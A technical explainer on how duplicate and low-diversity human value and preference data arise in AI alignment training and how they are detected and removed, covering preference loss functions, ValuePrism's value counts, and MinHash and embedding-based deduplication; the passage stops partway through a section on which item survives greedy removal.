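# Deduplication and diversity of human value data used to train AI alignment systems

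## What is human value data, and what counts as a duplicate in it?

Human value data is training data that records what people prefer, value or believe is right, or what a language model says they do. Developers use it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. A pretrained model can write in almost any voice, and value data trains it to favour some ways of answering over others. This is a large part of what developers mean by alignment, which is getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions and norms.

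Collecting such data from people can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and many newer projects have a language model supply the judgements instead. Models write quickly and repeat themselves, so a large dataset may hold far fewer distinct values than its size suggests. Deduplication finds and removes these repeats, but it can't add values that were never in the data. That problem often occurs alongside repetition and needs a different remedy.

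### The forms value data takes

The most common form of human value data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer someone preferred. For example, the prompt might be "My friend's novel is bad. What do I tell her?" One answer suggests warm praise, the other suggests telling her the truth gently, and the annotator picks the second. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be poor. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains more than 160,000 such pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes it as the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human labels.

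A label records a person's choice but not the reason for it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to capture the reasons as well in *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

A value statement is a short text that names a value, right, duty or principle, often tied to a situation. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents ValuePrism, a collection written by GPT-4. It pairs the situation "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" with the values "Honesty", which counts against the lie, and "Friend's well-being", which counts in favor of it. A value's valence is its direction, for or against the action.

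Principles for a constitution (here, a written list of rules that a developer trains a model to follow) look similar but are addressed to the model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should have, then reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

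Survey answers can also become training examples. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) draws on the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 120 societies. In one example, respondents rate how often journalists cover elections fairly, choosing from four options that range from "very often" to "not at all often". In the paper's baseline, the correct answer for training is the median of a group of respondents' answers.

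### How the data reaches a model

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives the model prompts with the responses it should produce, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those responses more probable. This is done by minimising a loss, which is the sum over examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response. Qi and colleagues use a variant in which the model picks a survey option instead of writing text, but the loss has the same form.

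Preference pairs need different handling because a label like "this one is better" doesn't provide text that developers can confidently train the model to imitate. In the classic method, the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

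To get scores out of comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The chance that somebody prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the training loss as a sum over all recorded triples of a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

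Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

Each term in the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. Every copy of a record adds its own term, so a pair that appears five times influences the scores five times as much as a pair that appears once. Averaging the terms instead of summing them doesn't change this ratio.

If two annotators compare the same two answers about the novel and disagree, the loss is lowest when the answers' scores are equal. Suppose a script then adds two copies of the first annotator's record, so that the data hold three votes for a and one for b, though neither annotator has changed their mind. If the model can give each answer any score, the best fit now puts the chance of preferring a at three quarters, which requires a to score log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than b. The loss would be exactly the same if two more annotators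 had really agreed with the first, because the formula treats a copy and a second opinion the same way.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge the gap. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(k·r), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and k sets how strongly training favours high scores. The accidental lead of log 3 multiplies the odds of answer a against answer b by 3 when k is 1, and by 27 when k is 3. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that strong optimisation can magnify scoring errors that looked minor.

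Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns the ideal solution around. If π₀ is the starting model and π the model in training, let L(a) stand for log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a. The score of an answer must then equal L/k plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that quantity cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the loss for a pair becomes

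−log σ((L(a) − L(b)) / k).

The model now learns from the pairs directly. The terms still add up pair by pair, and a copied pair still counts again.

Constitutional principles mostly reach a model in the same way. In Constitutional AI, which Huang and colleagues used, a language model compares two responses against a principle, and its judgment replaces an annotator's label. Huang and colleagues merged similar public statements because an idea with more entries in the list would otherwise have carried more weight.

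### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate repeats another item character for character, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate differs in wording but adds almost no new information. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found many near-duplicates in web and news text, such as two versions of a sentence that differ by a comma, or flight advertisements identical except for the cities and dates. They also observed that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a common source. In value data, two people who both care about honesty will seldom put it the same way, so a search for matching strings will usually miss that their statements express the same value.

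A semantic duplicate is a near-duplicate that has the same meaning as another item but shares few of its words. "Friends owe each other the truth" and "You should be honest with your friend" are semantic duplicates. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) checks its preference pairs for overlapping wording in one pass and for shared meaning in another. Items can also have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings, such as "You should lie to her" and "You should not lie to her."

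Researchers have given at least two usable answers to how much shared meaning makes two items duplicates, though neither was designed for values. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that reveal the answers to test problems. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This relation runs one way, so a general problem can cover a specific one without the reverse holding. Similarly, "never deceive anybody" covers "do not lie to your friend", but the rule about friends leaves out strangers.

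In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) treat two texts as effective duplicates when training on either one would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction. They took 1,000 educational web texts, made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and compared the directions. In small models, the directions for a text and its translation could be no more similar than those for two unrelated texts. In more capable models, they were much more similar. It is plausible that this also holds for short statements about values, though the results from web texts cannot establish it. If it does, a paraphrase that gave a less capable model something new may be closer to a plain copy for a more capable one.

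Different parts of a record can also be duplicated. The prompt may recur with different answers, sometimes by design. UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which allows six different pairs per prompt. The answers may also recur, as when a model gives the same advice in several phrasings. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often find and merge exact copies of an answer before training, but that answers that vary slightly around one substantive point are harder to handle. Finally, the whole pair may recur, including its label.

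Repetition is hardest to see when it is in the value expressed. One pair concerns a bad novel and another a friend's doomed business plan. They share no sentences, but in both the annotator chose candour over comfort. CoVal contains a milder case. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants separately asked for references to real-world pilots, examples of where the policy had been tried, and statistics from other countries with similar systems. The condensed version of the dataset covers all three requests with a single criterion.

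Whether a repeat is a fault depends on how the data is used. Qi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 94 survey questions 20 times to make a bigger training set. But they kept all the rewrites of a question together in either the training data or the test data, because a model trained on one wording would otherwise have already seen the answer when tested on another. They treated the rewrites as a single unit when dividing the data, and as separate examples otherwise.

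### Four kinds of diversity

People who call a dataset diverse may mean that its wording varies, that it covers many topics, that it expresses many values, or that many kinds of people had a say in it. These come apart easily. Take six statements about telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings:

1. You should be honest with your friend.
2. You ought to be honest with your friend.
3. Friends owe each other the truth.
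4. Do not deceive someone who trusts you.
5. Sparing a friend's feelings is a kindness.
6. Your friend has a right to decide with the facts in hand.

No two statements are identical, so a search for exact duplicates would keep all six. Statement 2 is a near-duplicate of statement 1, and statement 3 is a semantic duplicate of both. Statement 4 may be about honesty again, or about trust, which a person can betray without lying. With kindness and the friend's freedom to choose, the list contains three or four values, all on one topic. We can't tell from the text alone whether six volunteers from six countries wrote the list or one model produced it in a single reply.

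Small changes to the list can make it broader in one respect and narrower in another. If statement 1 were rewritten for six situations (a novel, a tax return, a used car, a medical diagnosis, a job reference and a game of cards), the list would cover more topics but only one value. Statements collected from six people on six continents might also all be about honesty. In some datasets, the set of values is fixed in advance. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses 594 different descriptions of how a person might endorse or act on a value, all written to fit the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which is about 59 descriptions per value. They need not be redundant, since acting on benevolence at work differs from doing so at home, but adding more descriptions would not add more values.

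Aggregating people's answers can hide the diversity among them. Suppose five respondents answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, and five others all answer 3. Both groups have a median of 3, so a model trained on medians receives the same label for a divided group as for a unanimous one.

None of the six statements expresses the view that the main thing is for a friend not to lose face in front of others. Deleting statements 2 and 3 would make the list tidier, but only a new statement can add that view.

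### The same value in two situations

Entries with the same value label can carry different information, so a shared label doesn't make them duplicates. In ValuePrism, for example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings but supports declaring one's full income to the tax authority. For using a friend's coupon, GPT-4 marked honesty as "either", because the answer depends on whether the friend gave permission. Each entry records how honesty applies in a particular case, and a pipeline that kept only one of the three would lose most of that guidance.

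A small change in circumstances can change whether a value counts for or against an action. Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido, the model they trained on ValuePrism, several versions of a scene in which one person kisses another. Consent was relevant in every version. It could count for or against the kiss when the description didn't say whether both people agreed, but it counted against the kiss when the description said that one of them did not.

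So entries should be compared by value, situation and valence together. Some will still be duplicates. For example, honesty opposing a lie about a friend's novel and honesty opposing a lie about a friend's painting are nearly the same lesson, and a developer might reasonably keep only one.

Criteria with opposite signs can also be duplicates. For a CoVal prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave a positive rating to a criterion for a neutral tone without praise or condemnation, and a negative rating to one for a tone that openly condemns or praises. Both ratings express the same preference because the wording and the sign are both reversed. When preparing the condensed version, Hitzig and colleagues therefore rewrote every criterion to have a positive weight before merging the repeats.

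## Why do generated value datasets contain so many near-duplicates?

A language model gives most of its probability to a few likely answers, so it produces a lot of repetition when a data pipeline calls it thousands of times without showing it its earlier answers. Preference training, fixed prompts, sampling several answers to one prompt, and merging datasets with common origins can all add more.

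### How many distinct values a generator yields

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This amounts to drawing a statement from an enormous list in which a few entries are likely and most are very unlikely. Many developers also exclude the least likely tokens. With top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This screens out gibberish, but it can also rule out an unusual value that begins with an unusual word.

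Suppose that a generator expresses a particular value with probability p on each draw, and that the draws are independent. The chance that N draws all miss this value is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding these chances over all the values gives

Expected number of distinct values after N draws = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^N].

Suppose a generator produces each of ten common values with probability 0.08 and each of 1,000 rare values with probability 0.0002. In 1,000 draws, about 800 produce common values, and the expected number of distinct values is about 191. In 10,000 draws, the expected number is about 875, less than five times as many, and over 9,000 of the records are repeats. The next draw then has less than a 3% chance of adding a new value.

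Some of this repetition is due to chance. If all 1,010 values were equally likely, 1,000 draws would yield only about 635 distinct values. The rest of the shortfall, from 635 down to 191, occurs because the generator produces some values much more often than others.

A value with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, however large N is. So more sampling can find rare values, with each new one taking more samples on average, but it can't find values that the generator never expresses.

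### How lopsided real models are

Researchers can't directly read the probability a model assigns to a whole idea, so they estimate it from samples. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this for more than 70 models. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots, drew 50 answers to each request from each model, and compared the answers' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions.

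When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

It's hard to know how alarming a similarity of 0.8 is. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two texts on the same subject will score higher than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of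 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The convergence is therefore real, but smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Counting ideas is more informative here than measuring distances. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 newer models to "Write a metaphor about time" and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The second most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some responses offered several metaphors), and there were 37 different comparisons in all. In 2,150 responses from the older models, a river appeared in 90.2%, and there were 144 different comparisons. This roughly matches the imaginary generator above, which produces a few ideas very often and many others rarely.

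Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried, so responses on other topics may vary more. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so their answers may be repetitive too, but neither study measured how varied human answers to the same prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

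GPT-4 seems to name some kinds of values much more often than others. For *DAILYDILEMMAS*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday moral dilemmas and name a value at stake for each person affected. They kept 1,360 dilemmas, balanced across 17 topics. When they sorted the values in that set by Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half, followed by courage at 22% and patience at 12%.

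Chiu and colleagues had also dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of the 50,000 dilemmas (one in 500), which left 301 values. There are good reasons to do this, since a label that appears only once may be a mistake. But a value as improbable as the rare ones in the example above would appear about ten times in 50,000 draws, and this filter would delete it.

### What preference training can add

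Pretraining makes some answers more likely than others because people write some things more often. Later training can widen the gap. Jiang and colleagues list alignment training, synthetic data and a lack of variety in the training data among the causes that earlier studies identified, but didn't test which of these explains their own results.

Preference training ideally multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k is the training strength. Two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other, so training narrows the range of answers only if the likelier ones score higher.

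Typicality bias would have exactly this effect. This is a tendency among annotators to prefer text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better than the alternative. Familiar text is generally also text that a pretrained model finds likely. Suppose, then, that the bias adds t·log p to the score of an answer whose starting probability is p. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the probability after training is proportional to

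p · e^(k·t·log p) = p^(1 + k·t).

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If k·t is 0.5, each common value in the earlier example becomes 8,000 times as likely as each rare one, up from 400 times. A thousand draws then yield about 22 distinct values instead of 191. Even 10,000 draws yield only about 126, fewer than 1,000 draws gave before. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real effect depends on how biased the labels are. But k multiplies the bias, so a slight preference for familiar answers could matter a good deal under strong training.

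Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models. Agreement was weaker among answers that people had rated about the same. Part of that drop is statistical, because ratings that barely vary give the scores little variation to match. Still, if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

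Preference training also tends to favour inoffensive answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that under the Bradley–Terry model, answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable tend to outscore answers that some people love and others reject. A model trained this way may express values that few people object to and seldom express contested ones.

### One prompt, used many times

A pipeline typically sends the model the same instructions each time, with perhaps one slot that changes, so the outputs vary little. *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2024) measured near-duplication for tasks such as describing Python code and solving arithmetic problems. It counted an example as a near-duplicate if its word overlap with any other example reached a set threshold. When a model generated the examples directly, more than half were near-duplicates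 on three of the five tasks analysed.

DataTune gives the model a different row of an existing dataset each time and asks it to convert that row into the new format. This nearly eliminated near-duplicates on three of the five tasks, which suggests that they came largely from input that varied too little. It did not do so on the other two, one on the timing of events and one on medical questions in Russian. None of the tasks involved value data. For value statements, a count based on word overlap would probably be too low, because it misses statements that express the same idea in different words.

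A template can also determine what the data are about. In *Alignment, Simplified*, first titled *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) asked pretrained models to write their own preference pairs. For each question, the model described how a helpful assistant would answer and how a malicious, useless one would, then wrote an answer in each style. The questions vary, but every pair contains the same contrast between a helpful answer and an unhelpful one. The first version of the paper suggested contrasting answers on several aspects instead.

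In an analysis added in early 2025, Adila and colleagues found that the diversity of these pairs fell as the number of samples grew. The formula above predicts a falling share of distinct items for any generator, even one that doesn't change. Their pipeline discarded pairs whose two answers were too similar, but that check doesn't catch one pair repeating another.

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. For ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "any and all potentially relevant values", but they also defined values using the examples of happiness, well-being, justice and freedom. The first three are among the five supporting values most closely tied to situations that a separate model judged good. The examples may not be the reason, because happiness and justice would be common in any list of values. To find out, somebody would have to run the same situations through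 a prompt without the examples.

Rewording a prompt does make the most common idea somewhat less frequent. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés, or to think of what most models would write and do something else, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Several answers to the same prompt

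Preference data need at least two answers per prompt, and developers often draw them all from one model or from a few similar ones. Halpern and colleagues describe how this usually produces many versions of one substantive answer, which differ in length or in the order of their explanations. The number of versions that end up in the data depends at least as much on sampling and filtering as on what people prefer.

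If 80.5% of responses use a river metaphor, two responses drawn at random will both use one about 65% of the time. An annotator who compares them is mostly judging the wording. Likewise, if both answers about a friend's bad novel recommend gentle honesty, the label may reflect which opening sentence was warmer and nothing about honesty or kindness. Such pairs can be useful for teaching style, but they add almost no new values to the dataset.

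Asking for several ideas in one reply seems to reduce repetition, because the model generates each new idea with the earlier ones in its context. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 132 of the 750 responses listed several metaphors instead of settling on one. Of the 37 metaphors in the sample, 26 appeared only in those lists.

### How ValuePrism was built, and what its counts mean

Sorensen and colleagues made ValuePrism partly in this way, with GPT-4 listing several values in each reply. They started from 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a model that gives moral judgements. A smaller language model removed entries that described no action or had nothing to do with morality, and a keyword search removed questions. Toxic and sexually explicit entries made up a disproportionate share of the pool, so the team drew 95% of its final set of about 31,000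 situations from the other entries.

GPT-4 received each situation in a separate prompt. It listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each in a sentence or so, and marked its valence.

| Kind of entry | Entries | Unique names | Average uses of each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 23 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 11 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 6 |

GPT-4 rarely used the same name twice within one reply. But it generated each reply without access to the others, so the same names recurred across thousands of situations.

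The unique counts overstate variety because they count each wording separately. The 12,800 duties include "Duty of honesty", "Duty to be honest", "Duty to be truthful" and "Duty to tell the truth". When Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar entries, the largest group held 177 entries about promoting and protecting welfare. Duties may look more varied than values partly because their names are longer, which leaves more room for rephrasing.

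However, entries that repeat a value's name are often only partly redundant, because the explanation and sometimes the valence change with the situation, as in the earlier honesty examples. Most of these entries are unnecessary only for a developer who just wants a list of value names.

The prompt's format also caused some repetition. It had separate headings for values, rights and duties, and GPT-4 often listed the same consideration under all three. Against robbing someone to eat, it listed justice (because robbery violates property rights), the right to property, and the duty to respect others' property. In favour, it listed survival, the right to food, and the duty to survive. In a count of distinct values, these six entries are closer to two, although a philosopher may have reasons to separate a right from its matching duty.

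None of these counts measures what is missing. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add any value that GPT-4 had overlooked, they got a suggestion 0.35% of the time. They also asked a separate panel of about 600 people, recruited to include marginalised groups, whether the list left out their own perspective, and the answer was yes about 30% of the time. Many who said yes didn't name what was missing, so the second figure is hard to interpret. But the gap between the two figures suggests that the first question alone would have made the list look more complete than it was.

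### Repetition in the human material, and in merged datasets

People also write near-duplicates. In ValuePrism, the largest cluster of human-written situations contains 732 about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and the next largest contains 81 about giving to charity. Other large clusters are about killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68) and the trolley problem (68), the philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. People using a machine that judges morality evidently tested it on textbook cases. The bear situations are odder and may be variations on an example people had seen.

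Generating several entries from each situation multiplies this repetition. GPT-4 wrote about seven entries per situation, so situations about stealing bread alone account for roughly 5,000 entries. Basing the prompts on human text makes them more varied, but only as varied as the text itself.

Merging datasets is a common way to get more variety, but it works less well when the datasets share an origin. ValuePrism and DailyDilemmas began with different human material, but GPT-4 supplied the values in both. Merging two datasets from one generator is like drawing more values from that generator. In the earlier example, two sets of 1,000 draws would contain about 191 values each and about 340 together, all from the same list of 1,010.

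Using a different model for each dataset should help more, but perhaps less than one would hope. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable and one if their answers had nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output might explain the overlap, but developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to check.

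## How are near-duplicates detected and removed?

Most deduplication pipelines work in stages and run the fastest test first, so that the slower tests have fewer items left to compare. Comparing items uses the most compute. A dataset of N items contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 24 billion for the 218,000 entries in ValuePrism and about 800 trillion for a collection of 40 million preference pairs. Much of the engineering goes into avoiding most of these comparisons.

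### Normalising and hashing

Copies of a text often differ in trivial ways, such as a capital letter or a double space. Normalisation removes these differences before matching. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, a study of reward models, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) converted equivalent characters to a single form, ignored capitalisation and collapsed runs of spaces. They used the normalised text only to find matches, and trained on the original.

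Software then computes a hash of each normalised text, which is a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. It stores each code in a table and drops any item whose code is already there. This takes one pass through the data, so doubling the data only about doubles the time. But changing a single word produces a completely different code, so hashing misses every near-duplicate.

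For preference pairs, the developer also has to choose which fields to hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, hashes the prompt and both answers. Hashing only the prompt would keep one pair per prompt and discard pairs with entirely different answers. If the hash also depends on which answer was preferred, then when two annotators disagree about the same answers, their records get different hashes and both are kept. Some developers may want this because the disagreement is informative, but Wang and colleagues removed duplicates with conflicting labels.

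### Exact matching in large preference datasets

Some very large preference datasets rely on exact matching alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team discarded any record whose conversation, preferred answer and rejected answer all matched those of another record. This removes exact copies that appear in more than one source but misses copies in which one answer has been reworded.

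Some pairs also contained two near-duplicate answers. When the user asked something vague, both answers sometimes asked for clarification in slightly different words. Liu and colleagues discarded a pair when annotators couldn't tell which answer was better.

Wang and colleagues combined two public datasets of 77,016 and 40,476 raw pairs and kept 96,855 pairs after cleaning. The cleaning removed 20,637 pairs (17.6%), which included duplicates, ties, invalid answers, pairs whose two answers were identical, and pairs that overlapped with test sets. The paper gives only the total, so duplicates made up at most 17.6% of the raw data, and perhaps much less.

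The 96,855 pairs in the cleaned data fall into 82,510 groups with the same final user message, so about 14,300 pairs repeat another pair's question. Their answers or earlier messages differ, so they may well add something, but a hash can't measure how much.

Later users of a dataset may not deduplicate it again. *Dolci-Instruct-DPO*, which the Olmo team published in 2025, has 259,922 preference pairs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) describes training on it without further deduplication, so any duplicates left in the published dataset were also in the training data.

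### Measuring overlap in wording

Programs find near-duplicates by scoring how similar two texts are. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common version of the score is 2L/(m + n).

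| First text | Second text | Jaccard | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should be honest with your friend | You ought to be honest with your friend | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| You should be honest with your friend | Friends owe each other the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to respect others' property | Duty to respect others' privacy | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Children should obey parents | Parents should obey children | 1.00 | 0.50 |

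The first and third rows have the same scores, but only the first is a restatement, so no threshold on either measure can merge the first pair without also merging the third. Opposites can score even higher. For example, "You should lie to her" and "You should not lie to her" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.83. Both measures completely miss the semantic duplicate in the second row.

Many pipelines make Jaccard similarity sensitive to order by comparing shingles, which are overlapping runs of words or characters. With runs of two words, the sentences about parents and children score 0.2 instead of 1. But one changed word alters several shingles, which lowers the score more in a short text because it has fewer of them. With runs of five words, the two honesty statements in the first row score only 0.17, whereas two 500-word web pages that differ by one word would score about 0.98.

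A threshold that suits web pages can be far too high for value statements. Shorter shingles help, but not always enough. *CuratorKIT* uses three-character shingles by default, and the two honesty statements score about 0.59 on these. An example configuration in the paper sets the threshold at 0.85, which would keep both statements.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Calculating the overlap for billions of pairs would take too long, so MinHash replaces each text with a short list of numbers that can be used to estimate the Jaccard similarity. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random, and the program records only the smallest number for each text. Each shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the recorded numbers match if and only if the shingle with the smallest number is in both texts. The chance of a match is therefore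 the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles, which is the Jaccard similarity, s. With 112 hash functions, each text has 112 numbers, and the fraction that match gives an estimate of s. The typical error is about 0.04 when s is 0.8.

This makes each comparison cheaper, but there are still as many of them. Locality-sensitive hashing reduces the number by dividing each list into b bands of r numbers. Two texts become a candidate pair only if all r numbers match in at least one band. The program can find these matches by grouping texts with identical bands, much as it finds exact duplicates. The numbers in one band all match with probability s^r, so

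P(candidate pair) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5 numbers each, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 match in a given band with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that none of the 20 bands match is about 0.0004, so the method finds the pair with probability of about 0.9996. At a similarity of 0.4, a given band matches with probability of about 0.01, and the method finds the pair with probability of about 0.19.

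More numbers per band make the test stricter. *FineWeb2* (2025) and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which both prepare web text in many languages, use 14 bands of 8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which collects web text about manufacturing, uses 20 bands of 20. The formula gives these chances of finding a pair:

| Setting | Similarity 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.9996 | above 0.9999 |
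| 14 bands of 8 (*FineWeb2*) | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 20 bands of 20 (*ManufactuBERT*) | below 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

At a similarity of 0.8, the first setting finds nearly every pair and the last finds about one in five, so a developer who reports only that they "used MinHash" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

Looser settings produce more false candidates, especially because most pairs in a dataset have little in common, so pipelines usually add a slower check. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses the full list of 112 numbers to estimate each candidate pair's similarity and requires at least 0.8. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks candidates with a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. The Beam team skipped this check for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, accepting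 some wrongful deletions in exchange for speed.

MinHash has the same weaknesses as the overlap score it estimates. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, used MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 and found that it missed paraphrases. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoided MinHash because it could have deleted prompts with different meanings. A language model had written the prompts, and many shared a template but differed in important details. Both errors can occur in generated value data, because the same model may restate honesty in a dozen ways and also write hundreds of duties that begin "Duty to respect".

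### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Embeddings can catch paraphrases. Two texts count as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. This step usually follows a check for similar wording. After MinHash, *DecomposeRL* removes any claim whose embedding similarity to one already kept is 0.70 or more. For *RMGAP*, a test set for reward models, Zhou and Li (2026) likewise removed exact repeats of prompts before semantic ones.

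Embedding-based detection takes more compute because a neural network has to process every text. Comparing the embeddings can also take a lot of compute. *Fine-T2I* describes comparing all pairs as infeasible at its scale, so its pipeline first compares prompts within groups and then makes a second pass for duplicates in different groups. The pipeline used a threshold of 0.8 and kept about 5.6 million prompts.

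Grouping entries before comparing them saves work. If a developer split ValuePrism's 218,000 entries into 1,000 equal groups and compared entries only within each group, the number of comparisons would fall from 24 billion to about 24 million. A second pass is useful because the first would miss paraphrases that landed in different groups.

Meaning-based methods can remove a lot even from data that has already been cleaned. *ManufactuBERT* started with web text in which each snapshot of the web had been deduplicated separately. After the text was filtered for manufacturing, MinHash followed by SemDeDup, an embedding-based method, together removed about 80% of the remaining documents. The paper doesn't report how much each method removed, and documents on one industry probably resemble each other more than value statements on many topics would.

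Newly generated batches can also repeat items from earlier ones. *CuratorKIT* stores the embeddings of accepted items on disk so it can compare new items with those from earlier runs.

The hard part is choosing the similarity threshold. A score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing across embedding models. With the model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, a threshold of 0.70 would wrongly flag as duplicates roughly half of the pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, and 0.8 would still flag at least a fifth.

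In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers for testing language models and discarded any item whose distance from the nearest other item in its group was less than 0.3. If distance here means one minus cosine similarity, this threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.7. Higher thresholds made the dataset much smaller without making it much more diverse.

After filtering, one model's average score on the English questions fell from 9.43 to 9.14 out of 10. The same model averaged 8.17 on questions from a human-written dataset. The filtered questions may have been slightly harder, but the scores don't show whether they were more varied.

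### Which item survives

If a program applied the *STELLAR-E* rule to every item at once, it would delete both members of each close pair. The usual solution is greedy removal: the program goes through the items in order and keeps each one unless it is too similar to something already kept. The result then depends on the order. Consider these three statements:

- A: You should be honest with your friend.
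- B: Do not deceive someone who trusts you.
- C: Do not betray someone who trusts you.

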